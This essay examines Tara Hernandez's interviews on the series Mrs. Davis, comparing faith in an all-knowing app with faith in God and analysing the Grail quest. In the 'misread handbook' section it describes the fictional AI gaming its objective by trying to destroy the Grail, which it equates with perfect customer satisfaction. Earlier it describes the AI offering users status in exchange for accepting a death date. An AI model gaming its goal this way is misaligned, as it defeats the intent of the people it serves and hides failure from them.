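# Tara Hernandez on AI and faith: Mrs. Davis as a rival to God

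## The series, its creators and the 2023 interviews

Tara Hernandez is an American television writer who co-created and ran *Mrs. Davis*, an eight-episode science-fiction comedy that streamed on Peacock from April 20 to May 18, 2023. Its heroine, Sister Simone (Betty Gilpin), is a nun who opposes Mrs. Davis, an artificial intelligence that billions of people consult through an app and obey more or less willingly. Hernandez's co-creator was Damon Lindelof, the writer behind *Lost*, *The Leftovers* and *Watchmen*. In the spring of 2023, they gave many interviews about why they had set a nun against an algorithm. These interviews are the main evidence for what Hernandez thinks about AI and faith, but she gave most of them with Lindelof, so it takes some care to tell her ideas from his.

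### From sitcoms to *Mercy House*

Hernandez came from network comedy. She spent nine years on *The Big Bang Theory*, a CBS sitcom about physicists, rising from assistant to writer, according to TheWrap's *‘Big Bang Theory’ EP Tara Hernandez Sets 19th-Century Sitcom Pilot Order*. From 2018 to 2021 she also wrote for its spin-off, *Young Sheldon*. Lussier says in *How Damon Lindelof and Tara Hernandez Found the Line With Mrs. Davis* that she wrote almost 200 episodes of the two shows, presumably counting every episode she worked on as part of the writing staff.

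When Hernandez knew that *The Big Bang Theory* was going to end, she wrote a script about endings called *Mercy House*. It was "pretty dark, pretty dystopian", she says in /Film's *Mrs. Davis Co-Creator Tara Hernandez On Crafting Peacock's Wild New Sci-Fi Series* (2023). The Daily Beast's *Nuns, Nazis, and Magic* gives the fullest account of the plot. Everyone in its world is born with an expiration date and grows up knowing it. Children whose dates are near often end up in an orphanage run by nuns. Lindelof recalls in Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Pits a Nun vs. a God-like AI* that the children had the date stamped on the bottom of their feet. The nuns find some humour in their situation, and Hernandez said the script raised the question of whether their outlook made sense in such a dark world.

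Nobody produced *Mercy House*, but its nuns and expiration dates reappear in the series. The one large change is that a user of Mrs. Davis agrees to an expiration date, whereas a child in *Mercy House* has no say in it.

Lindelof read Hernandez's script, *Mercy House*, because he was looking for a partner. After *Watchmen* he no longer wanted to be a showrunner, the head writer in charge of a series, so he asked studios and agencies for scripts by experienced television writers who had never run a show. He estimates that he received about 150. Hernandez credits Susan Rovner, then an executive at Warner Bros. and later at Peacock, with bringing them together. Hernandez was sitting on a swing on the *Young Sheldon* set when she heard the news, and she asked who was joking. Lindelof thought *Mercy House* was too dark to make, but he liked the writing and was surprised that a story with that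 premise could be funny.

### The phone calls of 2020

Hernandez says the pandemic hit the day after their first meeting. Two weeks into California's shutdown, they got back in touch and began talking by phone while walking around their separate neighbourhoods. They kept the nuns and the slightly futuristic setting but dropped the gloom. They kept returning to toilet paper, whether it was safe to touch a door handle, and what their doctor friends were saying. Hernandez told /Film that they "craved for someone to tell us what to do".

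The premise came from that craving. In Vulture's *‘If That App Existed, It Would Replace God’* (2023), Lindelof remembers Hernandez wishing aloud for an app that would tell them what to do. Within half an hour, he says, they had decided that the nuns should be fighting such an app, because it would end up replacing God. In TechCrunch's *Let’s talk about ‘Mrs. Davis’ and the show’s wild approach to AI* (2023), the pair say they started with an app that would sort safe activities from unsafe ones under the latest Covid rules, then imagined it also advising people on love and work, and finally doing away with religion.

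Lindelof and Hernandez reacted somewhat differently to the imagined app. In the Los Angeles Times' *The creators of ‘Mrs. Davis’ have a radical idea for AI*, Lindelof says he wanted it too but would not have trusted it, since every app on his phone was there to sell him something. In Broadcasting & Cable's *‘Mrs. Davis’ Hatched From ‘Creative Blind Date’*, Hernandez describes a shared fear of technology and a worry about addiction to it, but also the thought that it might lift people up.

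All this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a little over two and a half years after the calls (TechCrunch rounds the gap up to three). Warner Bros.'s *"Mrs. Davis" Receives New Series Order from Peacock* (2021), a press release of May 27, 2021, supports the creators' recollection of the timing. It announced ten episodes with Hernandez as showrunner and described the series as "an exploration of faith versus technology". Filming was under way by August 2022. The writers had in mind the voice assistants of the late 2010s, such as Siri and Alexa, and the social networks that harvested their users' data. Hernandez told the Los Angeles Times that the series came from "an anxiety of ours" and that she had not predicted chatbots would arrive by April 2023, though it had felt possible.

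She did know a little about machine-generated text by then. She and Lindelof had both enjoyed *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, a humorous book about AI by the researcher Janelle Shane. Hernandez compared Shane's dealings with her algorithm to raising a very funny pet, and told TechCrunch she had learned from the book that algorithms could be "super dumb and silly". The writers they hired included Jonny Sun, a doctoral candidate at MIT with a background in machine learning, and Nadra Widatalla, who knew video games. Sun spent months training models to generate episode titles from a synopsis and a script. Some of the results ran to 35 or 100 words. The title of the fifth episode, "A Great Place to Drink to Gain Control of Your Drink", came from these models.

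### How Mrs. Davis works for a user

The name Mrs. Davis belonged to Hernandez's teacher in first and second grade. Hernandez told Dunlap (2023), in *Peacock sci-fi series ‘Mrs. Davis’ premieres at SXSW*, that this teacher made her feel like the only pupil in a class of 30 or 40, and that an AI that tailors itself to each user could produce the same feeling. In Rotten Tomatoes' *Betty Gilpin & Co. on Deciphering Mrs. Davis*, she says the writers wanted a benevolent presence who would also "drop the hammer" on anyone out of line. They deliberately moved away from HAL and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. Users in the story call the AI "she", though Simone keeps correcting them to "it".

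A user opens the app on a phone, puts in an earbud and hears Mrs. Davis speak, but the audience never hears the voice. In *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof on creating the Peacock series 'Mrs. Davis'*, an NPR interview, Hernandez told Domonoske that she believes each user hears a different voice, the one that person needs to hear. She compared this to choosing a British accent for Siri.

Mrs. Davis then gives the user a quest, which is often a good deed. Vulture compares this to a Good Samaritan version of *Pokémon Go*, the phone game in which players walk real streets to catch imaginary creatures. The deed gives the user a sense of purpose and benefits the world. By the time the story opens, war and famine have ended.

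Users who complete their quests can earn virtual angel wings. Digital Trends' *Betty Gilpin and Damon Lindelof on their wild new sci-fi show* explains that other people see the wings by looking through the app. They are almost impossible to get and bring only status, much like a verification mark on a social network. The press notes for the series included a chatty message in Mrs. Davis's voice, which Golden Globes' *Mrs. Davis* reprints. In it, Mrs. Davis offers the reader a chance at wings but won't explain what they are until the reader becomes a user.

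As a shortcut, users can get wings immediately by accepting an expiration date, a day on which they agree to die. The offer is voluntary, and some people accept it.

People who refuse to use Mrs. Davis can still receive messages from the app through its users. A user walks up, asks permission to "proxy", and repeats aloud what the app says through an earpiece. The app has four billion users, about half of humanity, so one is nearly always nearby. At the Hollywood premiere, the promoters had men in suits with devices at their ears ask arriving guests whether they might proxy. The guests laughed and were uncomfortable. In the interview for *Mrs. Davis Has Something Important to Say About the Dangers of AI*, Johnston unintentionally did the same by reading the creators questions from ChatGPT.

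### Simone's grievances and the offer

Simone grew up as Elizabeth Abbott, the daughter of Reno magicians. As a nun, she makes jam in a convent outside the city and rides out to expose magicians who use their tricks to swindle people. Her quarrel with Mrs. Davis began with the loss of her family's living. Once anyone could ask an app how a trick worked, people lost the curiosity that magic depends on. She also holds Mrs. Davis responsible for her father's death. In the first episode, her objections to the algorithm are about her family rather than her religion.

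She refuses to speak to Mrs. Davis. Her former boyfriend Wiley (Jake McDorman) leads an organised resistance, so BGR's *Mrs. Davis on Peacock is both completely bonkers* (2023) overstates her isolation when it presents her as apparently the last person on Earth to hold out. But her refusal is unusually thorough. Even when she gives in and talks, she never puts in an earbud, so every word reaches her through a proxy.

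Over several days, the convent is put up for sale and then lost, the sisters have to move away, and German thugs who say they work for Mrs. Davis seize Simone. She gets free when Wiley arrives, and decides to confront the algorithm. They talk in an elementary school, with a kindergarten teacher as Mrs. Davis's proxy. Mrs. Davis offers to shut itself down if Simone finds and destroys the Holy Grail, the cup of Christ in medieval legend. Simone accepts, although she despises the algorithm's quests. The series doesn't explain why Mrs. Davis wants the cup destroyed until the last episode.

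### Who said what in the interviews

Hernandez's longest solo interview is with /Film. The website SYFY WIRE covered the series weekly, and Grebey's *Every Episode of Mrs. Davis, Recapped and Explained By the Creators* lists interviews with Hernandez alone on episodes 4 and 7 and with her and Gilpin on episode 5. Bennett interviewed Hernandez and Lindelof together about episode 2 for the site's *Jesus?! 'Mrs. Davis' creators Tara Hernandez & Damon Lindelof unpack that holy reveal*. For TV Guide, Connolly interviewed Hernandez and Gilpin about Jay, the falafel cook who turns out to be Jesus, in *Mrs. Davis Star Betty Gilpin and Creator Tara Hernandez Reveal the Truth*. Lindelof joined them for Connolly's *How the Mrs. Davis Finale Got Its Wings*, for which the creators spoke in April 2023, before that year's writers' strike.

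| Who speaks | Question and answer, speakers marked | Article with selected quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez alone | /Film | |
| Hernandez and Gilpin | | Connolly on Jay |
| Hernandez and Lindelof | Domonoske; Lussier | Vulture; Los Angeles Times; The Daily Beast; BGR; Broadcasting & Cable |
| Hernandez, Lindelof and cast | Dunlap; Digital Trends | TechCrunch; Den of Geek; Johnston; Rotten Tomatoes; Connolly on the finale |

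The interviews that label each speaker are a safer guide to who said what, because the articles sometimes get the credit wrong. In Vulture, Hernandez says that their early pandemic questions "all felt like hearsay and speculation". Golden Globes quotes the same passage but runs her sentence into Lindelof's next one, so he appears to have said both.

Who first wished for the app matters more, because the whole premise depends on that wish. The Daily Beast traces it to a thought Lindelof had during lockdown, but that is the reporter's paraphrase. In Vulture, Lindelof himself credits Hernandez with the wish, and the Los Angeles Times column also presents it as her quip. Lindelof's account is fairly reliable because he is giving away credit for a good idea. Hernandez is more modest and says "we", both to Den of Geek and on a festival panel that Hunter reported in *Nuns invade SXSW*. So the wish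 was very probably hers, while the sentence about replacing God, which gave the Vulture piece its headline, is Lindelof's account of the idea the two of them had reached half an hour later.

Accounts of *Mercy House*, Hernandez's early pilot, are similarly confused. According to Hunter, it was already about a nun and an AI, and Broadcasting & Cable says the script Lindelof first read was for *Mrs. Davis*. Neither account fits the plot that Hernandez and Lindelof describe elsewhere, which has no AI, or Hernandez's statement to /Film that what they kept from it was the nuns and the near-future world.

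The two creators also don't always agree when they are interviewed together. When Domonoske asked what Mrs. Davis sounds like, Hernandez gave her answer about a voice for every user, while Lindelof said he did not want to know. Where they do agree, the number of articles is a poor measure of the evidence, because every account of the phone calls comes from the same two people on the same publicity tour.

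Hernandez has since written a pilot for CBS, *The Tillbrooks* (originally titled *Regency*), a family sitcom set in nineteenth-century England. TheWrap's *‘Eternally Yours’ Vampire Comedy From ‘Ghosts’ Creators Gets Picked Up to Series* reports that the network passed on it in 2026. Her known remarks on AI and faith all date from 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. More recent statements about AI under her name are likely to come from someone else. WeAreDevelopers' *Tara Hernandez* profiles a vice president at the software company MongoDB who speaks about using AI in engineering teams and has no connection to the series.

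## Why a nun, and how belief in AI compares with belief in God

Hernandez had put nuns in *Mercy House* before she wrote about AI, so her reasons for liking them have little to do with technology. When Domonoske asked what drew her to nuns, she said that women whose passion was the divine were a complete change from the physicists of *The Big Bang Theory*, whose passion was science. She was struck by the nuns' "full and total commitment", which she said was far outside her own experience, and she wanted to understand it. She told Vulture that she responds to people who commit, and couldn't imagine a deeper commitment than that of women "who literally take vows".

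Hernandez also wanted the convent to be a happy place. She and Lindelof avoided the strict disciplinarians of other nun stories, and they weren't much interested in self-denial or the fear of losing one's faith. Her model was *The Sound of Music*, and she likened Simone to its heroine, Maria, running on the hilltop. Maria leaves her convent but keeps her joy and her sense of justice.

In *I Thought I Was Done With Catholicism. Then I Watched Mrs. Davis*, Johnston recalls planning as a teenager to join the Daughters of St. Paul, an order that spreads the word of God through the media, and then leaving the Church at college. Johnston expected Simone's habit to be decoration or the remnant of a tragic past, and was shocked to find a community of women who make jam, sing and look after horses. Gilpin, the daughter of an Episcopal priest, prepared for the role by talking to three nuns. She told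 Digital Trends that giving things up seemed to have tripled the nuns' "other powers and senses and connections".

Hernandez gave TechCrunch the reason that does concern technology. She wanted viewers to ask whether technology was helping or hurting them, and a nun was "a natural pairing" because she is asking the same kind of question about her faith. This is a little at odds with the admiration for total commitment. A nun can keep her vows and still have questions, but Simone doesn't seem to have many in the first episode. Gilpin thinks that Simone at that point would have called herself a perfect nun, fully evolved, with nothing left to learn. Hernandez's remark describes the series as a whole better than its opening, because Simone's questions come later. They are more about her relationship with Jesus than about whether he exists.

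### Would the app replace God?

Lindelof's line in Vulture, that an app telling people what to do "would ultimately replace God", is a conclusion without an argument. Neither creator spelled out the steps. The following reconstruction is one way to fill them in:

1. People turn to God because they need guidance.
2. The app gives guidance whenever anyone asks for it.
3. When something new meets a need more easily, people stop going to whatever met it before.

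If all three are true, people with the app will stop turning to God.

The first premise probably looked stronger in the spring of 2020, when the creators wanted something to "guide us through this very confusing time", as Hernandez told Den of Geek. But guidance is a small part of what the sisters get from their religion. They have also made vows, they worship, and they live and work together, and an app that answers questions provides none of this. Simone became a nun for a different reason. In *The MRS. DAVIS Team Breaks Down TV's Most Unconventional Love Triangle* (Roffman, 2023), Gilpin recalls the creators telling her that Simone fell in love with Jesus first and entered the convent to be with him.

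Mrs. Davis, however, offers much more than the app discussed in those early phone calls. Its quests give users a purpose, its wings give them status, and its voice makes them feel cared for. An app that only sorted safe activities from unsafe ones might have replaced a public health website. Mrs. Davis competes with religion in several ways, so Lindelof's conclusion is more plausible for the series than for the idea that led to it.

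A remark by Lindelof counts against the second premise. He told Rotten Tomatoes that an algorithm can only give people the answers it predicts they will like. Guidance from a confessor or a friend sometimes means hearing what you would rather not, so if he is right, the app doesn't give much guidance. It could still replace God for people who only wanted reassurance. In the same article, Gilpin similarly complains that life with such an AI is "a feedback loop of validation". Both descriptions are a bit unfair to Mrs. Davis, which also gives some good instructions. It sends its users out to help strangers and has apparently ended war and famine.

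The third premise is the weakest, because people often take advice from several sources at once. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds during 2025. It asked how religious they were, how often they prayed and went to services, and how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. More religious people sought it more often. The main explanation in its statistical model was a general habit of seeking advice widely, measured with 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. A greater willingness to see chatbots as moral authorities explained a smaller part. This looks like people adding an adviser rather than replacing one. But the study can't rule out replacement, because it surveyed each person only once and so couldn't show whether anyone prayed less after a year of using a chatbot. It also cites earlier studies suggesting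 that exposure to robot preachers weakens religious commitment.

Other recent figures show that many people use AI for religious purposes and many are uneasy about it. Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* reports an OpenAI analysis that counted about 70 million religion-related requests a week in the year to September 2026. Some 22 million were about understanding religious texts, and roughly 16 million were about beliefs, meaning or spiritual guidance. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* notes that some users may have been curious about other faiths. In a survey of 1,514 American adults in November 2025, the research company Barna found that about a third of practising Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or help with the Bible in the past month. According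 to 660 AM The Answer's *Christians Are Turning to Artificial Intelligence for Spiritual Guidance, Survey Finds*, 34% of practising Christians thought AI's spiritual advice was as trustworthy as a pastor's, yet 72% worried about AI replacing God. Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, calls the data "genuinely confounding" in Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*. The wider public is warier still. In a Pew survey of about 5,000 Americans, 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025). None of these surveys followed people over time either.

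Lindelof has described two ways AI might threaten religion besides giving better advice. He suggested to Rotten Tomatoes that, as data accumulates, technology might begin to disprove the tenets of people's faiths. The series is an odd place to explore this, because Jesus is real in it and a machine with perfect information would have to confirm that. He also asked Den of Geek how close the world was to an AI that said it was Jesus and used all of scripture to guide people. Something like that soon appeared in a Swiss chapel, where an art installation featured an "AI Jesus", according to Church Times. At least some believers were quick to object when Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024. Zheng and colleagues recount that the character lost its clerical title within two days because of the backlash.

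### How the two beliefs work

Reason's *Mrs. Davis Tests the Limits of Science and Faith* (2024) asks when an advanced algorithm begins to mimic people's conception of God. In the story, Mrs. Davis already does so. It knows a great deal about everyone, speaks through human beings, and seems to work miracles. Russell's *The Saints and Algorithms of Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof’s “Mrs. Davis”* (2023) attributes these miracles to the unseen labour of users completing their quests.

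Nobody needs faith to accept that Mrs. Davis exists, because it answers. Users take on trust that its advice is good and that it cares about them. Most religious people have to take God's existence on trust as well. Russell, a Catholic writing in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes God as "silent, diffuse, absent" and Mrs. Davis as "loud, obvious, responsive". A user never has to be alone, uncertain or still. He suspects that many people may want a substitute that visibly does what religion only hints at. Gilpin told TechCrunch that she understands the impulse to follow something that claims to have all the answers, particularly during the pandemic, when people had so few. But she thinks that letting a robot spare people such moments works against the purpose of being alive.

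The creators developed the likeness between Mrs. Davis and God most fully in how both speak through intermediaries. Lindelof compared proxying to Moses coming down from the mountain to report what God had said, and he liked the mystery of a voice that the audience never hears. Moses's listeners mostly had to take his word for it, but anyone who doubts a proxy can put in an earbud and listen. Most people in the story hear Mrs. Davis directly and know about God from other people. Simone refuses to use an earbud, so she hears Mrs. Davis only through proxies, but she talks to Jesus directly.

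Mrs. Davis also speaks to each user in a voice fitted to them. Hernandez told Domonoske that Mrs. Davis "can make us all feel like the chosen one". Lindelof explained the joke, which is that films and novels are full of heroes chosen by destiny, like Neo and Harry Potter, and Mrs. Davis tells everybody that they are one. Christians also believe that God knows and loves each of them individually, so personal attention can't be what distinguishes Mrs. Davis from God. A nun's vows are a better candidate, because she promises to live by a rule that she didn't design and that won't change to suit her.

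Even this difference is less clear in Simone's case. Johnston used to dread being a "Cafeteria Catholic", an insult for people who pick the doctrines they like. After watching Simone follow her own conscience and wear trousers with her habit, Johnston came to think there was nothing shameful in it. Johnston was moved by a faith that is personal and needn't match the official one. But a religion that believers adjust to fit themselves is rather like the service Mrs. Davis provides, and Johnston's essay has no answer to this. One could reply that Simone adjusts the rules to do what she thinks is right, whereas a machine would adjust them to keep her happy.

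Both beliefs involve reward. Russell objects to wings because he thinks people should practise virtue without a technological incentive, and he asks what has happened to conscience if strangers need an app to be kind. But Christianity has its own incentives, including heaven. Wings differ mainly because other people can see them during the user's lifetime, so they also reward users for appearing good. The argument about motives matters less to the person being helped, since someone given a meal by a user chasing wings still gets to eat.

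The two beliefs differ more sharply on community. Culturess' *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof use Mrs. Davis to question human connection* (2023) reports Hernandez's remark that people shut in their homes during the pandemic still felt isolated when they talked by phone. The article adds that people might have found connection at church a century ago and now look for it on a screen, although this is a paraphrase and the thought may not have been hers. Lindelof distinguished between using a phone to talk to someone, which connects two people, and scrolling through social media or playing Wordle, which connects a person to an algorithm.

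Russell builds his main argument on the same distinction. He argues that surrender to God differs from surrender to an algorithm partly because it involves faith and doubt, and because believers have to keep renewing it. His larger reason is that people find holy guidance only by turning towards one another. This describes the convent well but is less convincing as a criticism of Mrs. Davis, whose quests often consist of helping a stranger and whose users will stop in the street to pass on a message. These users do meet other people, but the algorithm arranges the meeting, and one of them may be there to earn wings.

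### A nun who has proof

The contrast between a silent God and a talkative machine doesn't hold for the heroine, Simone. When she prays, she finds herself in a small restaurant where Jay, who is Jesus, cooks her falafel and talks to her. He is also her husband. Some nuns call themselves brides of Christ, and Roffman records Hernandez telling reporters that the writers wanted to depict this "very literally". She thought that people who had never joined a religious order would at least understand love. Patheos' *Peacock's 'Mrs. Davis' Is Theologically and Narratively Bonkers* (2023) quotes a similar explanation she gave TV Guide, that when she and Lindelof considered their own relationships with faith and the church, love was the one thing they could "grasp onto".

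Simone's upbringing may help explain why she needs to meet Jesus to believe in him. In a Los Angeles Times (2023) profile, Gilpin points out that Simone's magician parents taught her to look for the trick up someone's sleeve and to believe that nothing in life is inexplicable. Her relationship with Jay, who is Jesus, overturns this belief, but it also means she has never had to believe in him without evidence. "What is your faith if you are given proof?" Gilpin asked in Digital Trends, adding that there is no risk for Simone "like there is for Mother Superior", the head of the convent, who has made the same commitment without meeting Jay.

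Gilpin goes further in Roffman, wondering whether Simone is cheating a little, since she has all the answers and can see Jesus whenever she wants. Gilpin says Simone learns from watching people use AI that constant access to something that gives you what you want isn't necessarily a full relationship. This makes it hard to read the series as a simple contest between faith and technology, because at the start Simone's religious life has much in common with a user's life with Mrs. Davis. She asks, someone answers, and she feels better.

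Two differences remain. First, Simone's proof is private. Jake McDorman, who plays Wiley, says his character faces two unpleasant possibilities: his ex-girlfriend left him for the real Jesus, or she is out of her mind and imagines that she did. Wiley has only her word for what happens in the restaurant, whereas he could test Mrs. Davis with an earbud. Second, proof of existence doesn't settle everything that faith is about. Married people seldom doubt that their spouses exist, but they still have to trust them and keep promises to them. If faith means this kind of trust, Simone can have it, and Hernandez's decision to write a love story was sensible. But trust is easy while the other person is always available, and Simone's is properly tested only when she has to face losing Jay's company. The Mother Superior is a better example of faith as belief without proof, because Simone has proof.

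### What religious reviewers made of it

Catholic critics mostly liked the show's portrayal of the convent but not its theology. In *TV Review*, written for the Catholic agency OSV News, Mulderig (2023) calls the series "theologically deeply flawed" and in questionable taste, having reviewed only two episodes. He objects mainly to a revelation at the end of the second episode, which he doesn't disclose but which is evidently Jay's identity. He still says the series isn't anti-religious, and he counts the happy, close-knit sisters among its strengths.

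Kate O'Hare, a Catholic writer who covers entertainment, is friendlier in Patheos. She finds the theology "wack" and strongly dislikes the treatment of the Virgin Mary, but she notes that nobody mocks the nuns for believing, and that the writers are far more sceptical about making a god of technology than about God. She complains that they came close to the central truth of Christianity and then veered away. She thinks writers can't be truly passionate about something they don't consider real. Hernandez's remark that a nun's commitment is far outside her experience gives this some support, but Johnston wept at Simone's path to becoming a sister, so the distance can't have ruined the result for everyone.

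O'Hare also argues that the internet can never be God because flawed human beings made it. Russell makes a similar argument: a person wrote Mrs. Davis's commands, so its users are really talking to a "frozen human simulacrum". The argument works within the story, where Jesus is real and Mrs. Davis is software. Outside the story, it will mainly persuade people who already believe in God, because atheists think human beings made God too. O'Hare anticipates this reply and attributes it to Hollywood.

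Amy Welborn's review in Angelus News is the most relevant to the comparison between the two beliefs. She praises the "joyous, positive depiction of life in a religious community" and credits the writers with taking the bride of Christ seriously, even if they may not know the Christian tradition of mystical marriage. The errors don't offend her, but it bothers her that the series offers useful insights into the power and toll of the algorithm and far fewer into religion, where Jesus has limited powers and Mary has strange motives concerning the Grail. Simone has to represent faith almost alone. Brian Tallerico makes a related criticism in his RogerEbert.com review of the whole season. He says the writers raise ideas and then drift off to the next one, and he isn't sure they know whether it matters if God or Alexa wins.

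Hernandez's account helps explain the imbalance Welborn describes. She and Lindelof looked for the part of faith that anyone could relate to and settled on love, which made the marriage convincing but left out much of the theology. Welborn wishes they had asked what Mrs. Davis offers that Jesus doesn't. The story offers part of an answer, since Jay stays in his restaurant, where hardly anyone visits him, while Mrs. Davis sends strangers across the street to speak even to people who have refused to use it.

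## The Holy Grail quest as a test of devotion

In medieval legend the Grail tends to go to the knight who deserves it, so Simone's side of the deal with Mrs. Davis can naturally be read as a test of her devotion. The publicity encouraged this reading. According to the season synopsis on Rotten Tomatoes, she will "prove the strength of her faith", and in the synopsis for the finale her love for Jay is "put to the test".

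Hernandez doesn't appear to have called the quest a test of devotion in any interview. She told /Film that she liked the word "adventure", because "faith versus technology" could just as well describe something heavy like *The Terminator*. She summarized the show as a nun going on an epic adventure to find the Grail and destroy an all-powerful AI. So the idea of a test has to come from the story, and it matters who might be testing Simone.

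### A hero like everyone else

Lindelof told Domonoske that an algorithm built to give people what they want will settle on what they already know, which in storytelling means clichés. So Mrs. Davis chooses a quest for the Grail, "the most overused MacGuffin" (a MacGuffin is an object that matters mainly because the characters are chasing it). JQ, one of Wiley's men in the resistance, makes much the same point when he tells Simone that "Algorithms love cliches", a line quoted in /Film's *Mrs. Davis Makes A Crisis Of Faith All-Too-Literal*.

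Hernandez told The Daily Beast that the writers kept a list of "Grail expectations", the things viewers expect from a Grail story, such as Nazis and a sword. They could use as many as they liked because, as she put it, "We're dealing with an algorithm."

The chosen one is another cliché, and Mrs. Davis gives every user that title, so it is no evidence of merit. If Simone's quest came from the same habit, it shows only that Mrs. Davis had worked out what kind of story might appeal to Simone.

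In *‘If That App Existed, It Would Replace God’*, Hernandez likens Simone to Frodo Baggins, "a reluctant hero character chosen by circumstance". Frodo, the hobbit in *The Lord of the Rings*, inherits a dangerous ring from an older relative and has to carry it to the one place where he can destroy it. The comparison fits well, since Simone also has to get rid of a famous object rather than win it, and she also goes home at the end. But it does little to support the idea of the quest as a test, because a hero chosen by circumstance is just the person who happened to be there. It leaves open what the hero turns out to be like under pressure.

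### The misread handbook

The finale gives another explanation for the quest. Whenever Simone mentioned her mother, Celeste, the people proxying for Mrs. Davis would glitch, and some of them recited an address. Simone goes there and finds Joy (Ashley Romans), the programmer who wrote the original code. Putting together Joy's account and the summary in Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Ending Explained*, the error goes like this:

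1. Joy designs an app for Buffalo Wild Wings, an American chain of chicken-wing restaurants. The company wants something simple for its customers, but she pitches an app that rewards people for acts of service.
2. She has to put the first page of the employee handbook into the code. It includes the sentence "100% customer satisfaction is our Holy Grail."
3. The company rejects the app. Joy strips out the corporate information and releases the code for anyone to use. Other programmers presumably change it, and it spreads to phones around the world with traces of the handbook still inside.
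4. The AI finds that it can't satisfy all of its users.
5. It takes the handbook's figure of speech to be about an actual cup, and decides that somebody must destroy the cup.

The last step, destroying the Grail, is odd because an AI that took the sentence literally might be expected to look for the Grail and keep it. *Mrs. Davis Perfected the Mystery Box Show* (Johnston, 2023) quotes in full Joy's explanation that the code is gaming its target by "taking your holy bowl out of the equation". The handbook equates perfect satisfaction with the Grail, so if there is no Grail, the AI has no goal to miss. The AI mistakes a metaphor for a fact, and then treats getting rid of the standard as a way of meeting it, even though destroying the cup wouldn't make any customer happier.

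Johnston writes that Joy only "assumes" this is what happened, while Den of Geek presents the same reasoning as the AI's own. Joy's theory is also hard to reconcile with Lindelof's. If Mrs. Davis needed the cup gone, it would have sent someone after it even if nobody had ever heard of the Grail. Perhaps both are right, and the task Mrs. Davis needed done also happened to make a familiar story.

Lindelof told Connolly that the writers had the Grail quest first and then thought of the line about customer satisfaction, the reverse of the order in the plot. He and Hernandez kept seeing Buffalo Wild Wings advertisements during sports broadcasts. Once the company agreed to take part, the writers went through its employee handbook for more jokes, which is why users earn wings and have expiration dates like those on coupons. In Syfy Wire's *The Buffalo Wild Wings Connection Explained in Mrs. Davis*,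 Hernandez says that the company's name was a placeholder for a long time because they never expected permission to use it. She found it funny that the wizard behind the curtain turned out to be a "corporate entity".

Simone responds to all this with "This is so dumb", and Joy agrees that algorithms are "super dumb". Hernandez used the same words about what she had learned from Janelle Shane's book. If Joy is right, the quest was only meant to get a cup destroyed, and Mrs. Davis was never testing Simone's devotion.

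### What Jesus and the Grail's guardians ask

Simone was already taking orders before Mrs. Davis gave her any. According to The Cinemaholic's *Mrs. Davis Episode 7 Recap and Ending Explained*, Jay and a figure called the Boss used to choose which magicians she exposed. The Boss then told her to go after the algorithm, which Jay opposed. Simone assumed the Boss was God, but in the seventh episode she learns that the Boss is Jay's mother, Mary, who sent her after Mrs. Davis because she also wanted the Grail destroyed. Mary and Mrs. Davis are therefore both behind the quest, but Mary's reasons, unlike Mrs. Davis's, have nothing to do with a restaurant.

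Jay's own requests are less consistent. He warns Simone against hunting the AI, yet in the second episode he gives her a drawing of Clara, the last person known to have had the Grail. In that episode Mrs. Davis also fills a stretch of desert with pianos so that a man can find the right one. Hernandez, who co-wrote the episode, told Bennett that she wanted to put this near-miracle beside the revelation of who Jay is, as "two opposing sides of the coin". The scene seems to affect Simone, who admits, according to a TV Obsessive recap, that she had forgotten to pray for the man. Jay worries that Mrs. Davis is making Simone doubt him, and he reminds her of her vows.

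He asks for obedience more directly in the fourth episode, when he wants her to take a very expensive king cake to the Pope and doesn't tell her why. A king cake has a small figurine of a baby hidden inside, and whoever gets it is supposed to have a lucky year. Peacock's *Mrs. Davis, Beautiful Things That Come with Madness* says the errand "forces Simone to honor her vows". She stops honouring them when she learns that Jay has had other lovers. She sits down on the Vatican steps, eats the cake herself and chokes on the figurine. /Film points out that eating every slice guaranteed she would be the lucky one. It also compares her shock with that of nuns in the 1960s who felt that the reforms of the Second Vatican Council had made them no more special than other believers.

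If the cake was a test of obedience, Simone failed it, but the errand had a kind purpose. As a boy, the Pope used to leave king cake on the altar for Jesus and never knew whether he got it. TV Obsessive interprets Jay's cake as a peace offering. Simone might have been more willing if Jay had told her the purpose.

The Grail's guardians ask for a different kind of devotion. The Sisters of the Coin are a secret order of women who pose as bankers. According to Syfy's *Recap* of the fifth episode, they must keep the Grail moving, show it to one per cent of the world's population every year, and never drink from it. They believe that neglecting these duties causes disasters like the one at Pompeii. Clara, whose mother Mathilde belongs to the order, steals the Grail and spends ten years trying to destroy it with her father, a scientist named Schrodinger. They find that most of the rules are false,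 although the Grail does smell if nobody moves it. When Clara finally drinks from it, she looks peaceful and says "Whatever it takes" before her head explodes.

Simone owes the Sisters nothing, and she can only finish the quest by breaking their most important rule. Schrodinger's story better shows how the series treats vows. He had sworn to destroy the Grail and suspected that whoever received Clara's liver could safely drink from it. When he learned the liver had gone to two children, Simone and Wiley, he fed the Grail to a sperm whale so he wouldn't be tempted to test his theory on them. He abandoned his vow because keeping it might have killed somebody. After hearing this story, Simone repeats Clara's words, "Whatever it takes". At this point she still mainly wants to get rid of Mrs. Davis.

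### Drinking for the right reason

Simone reaches the Grail by letting the whale swallow her. Inside, she finds herself in Jay's restaurant, now flooded, and goes through a door that had always been locked. Mary is waiting in a tomb with her son's body. She explains that she made the Grail from his skull three days after his death because she feared the Romans would take him away. It let her keep seeing him, but it trapped him between life and death. He can't leave the restaurant or eat the falafel he cooks for everyone else. "I created this cursed object out of selfishness," she says, in a line Looper quotes.

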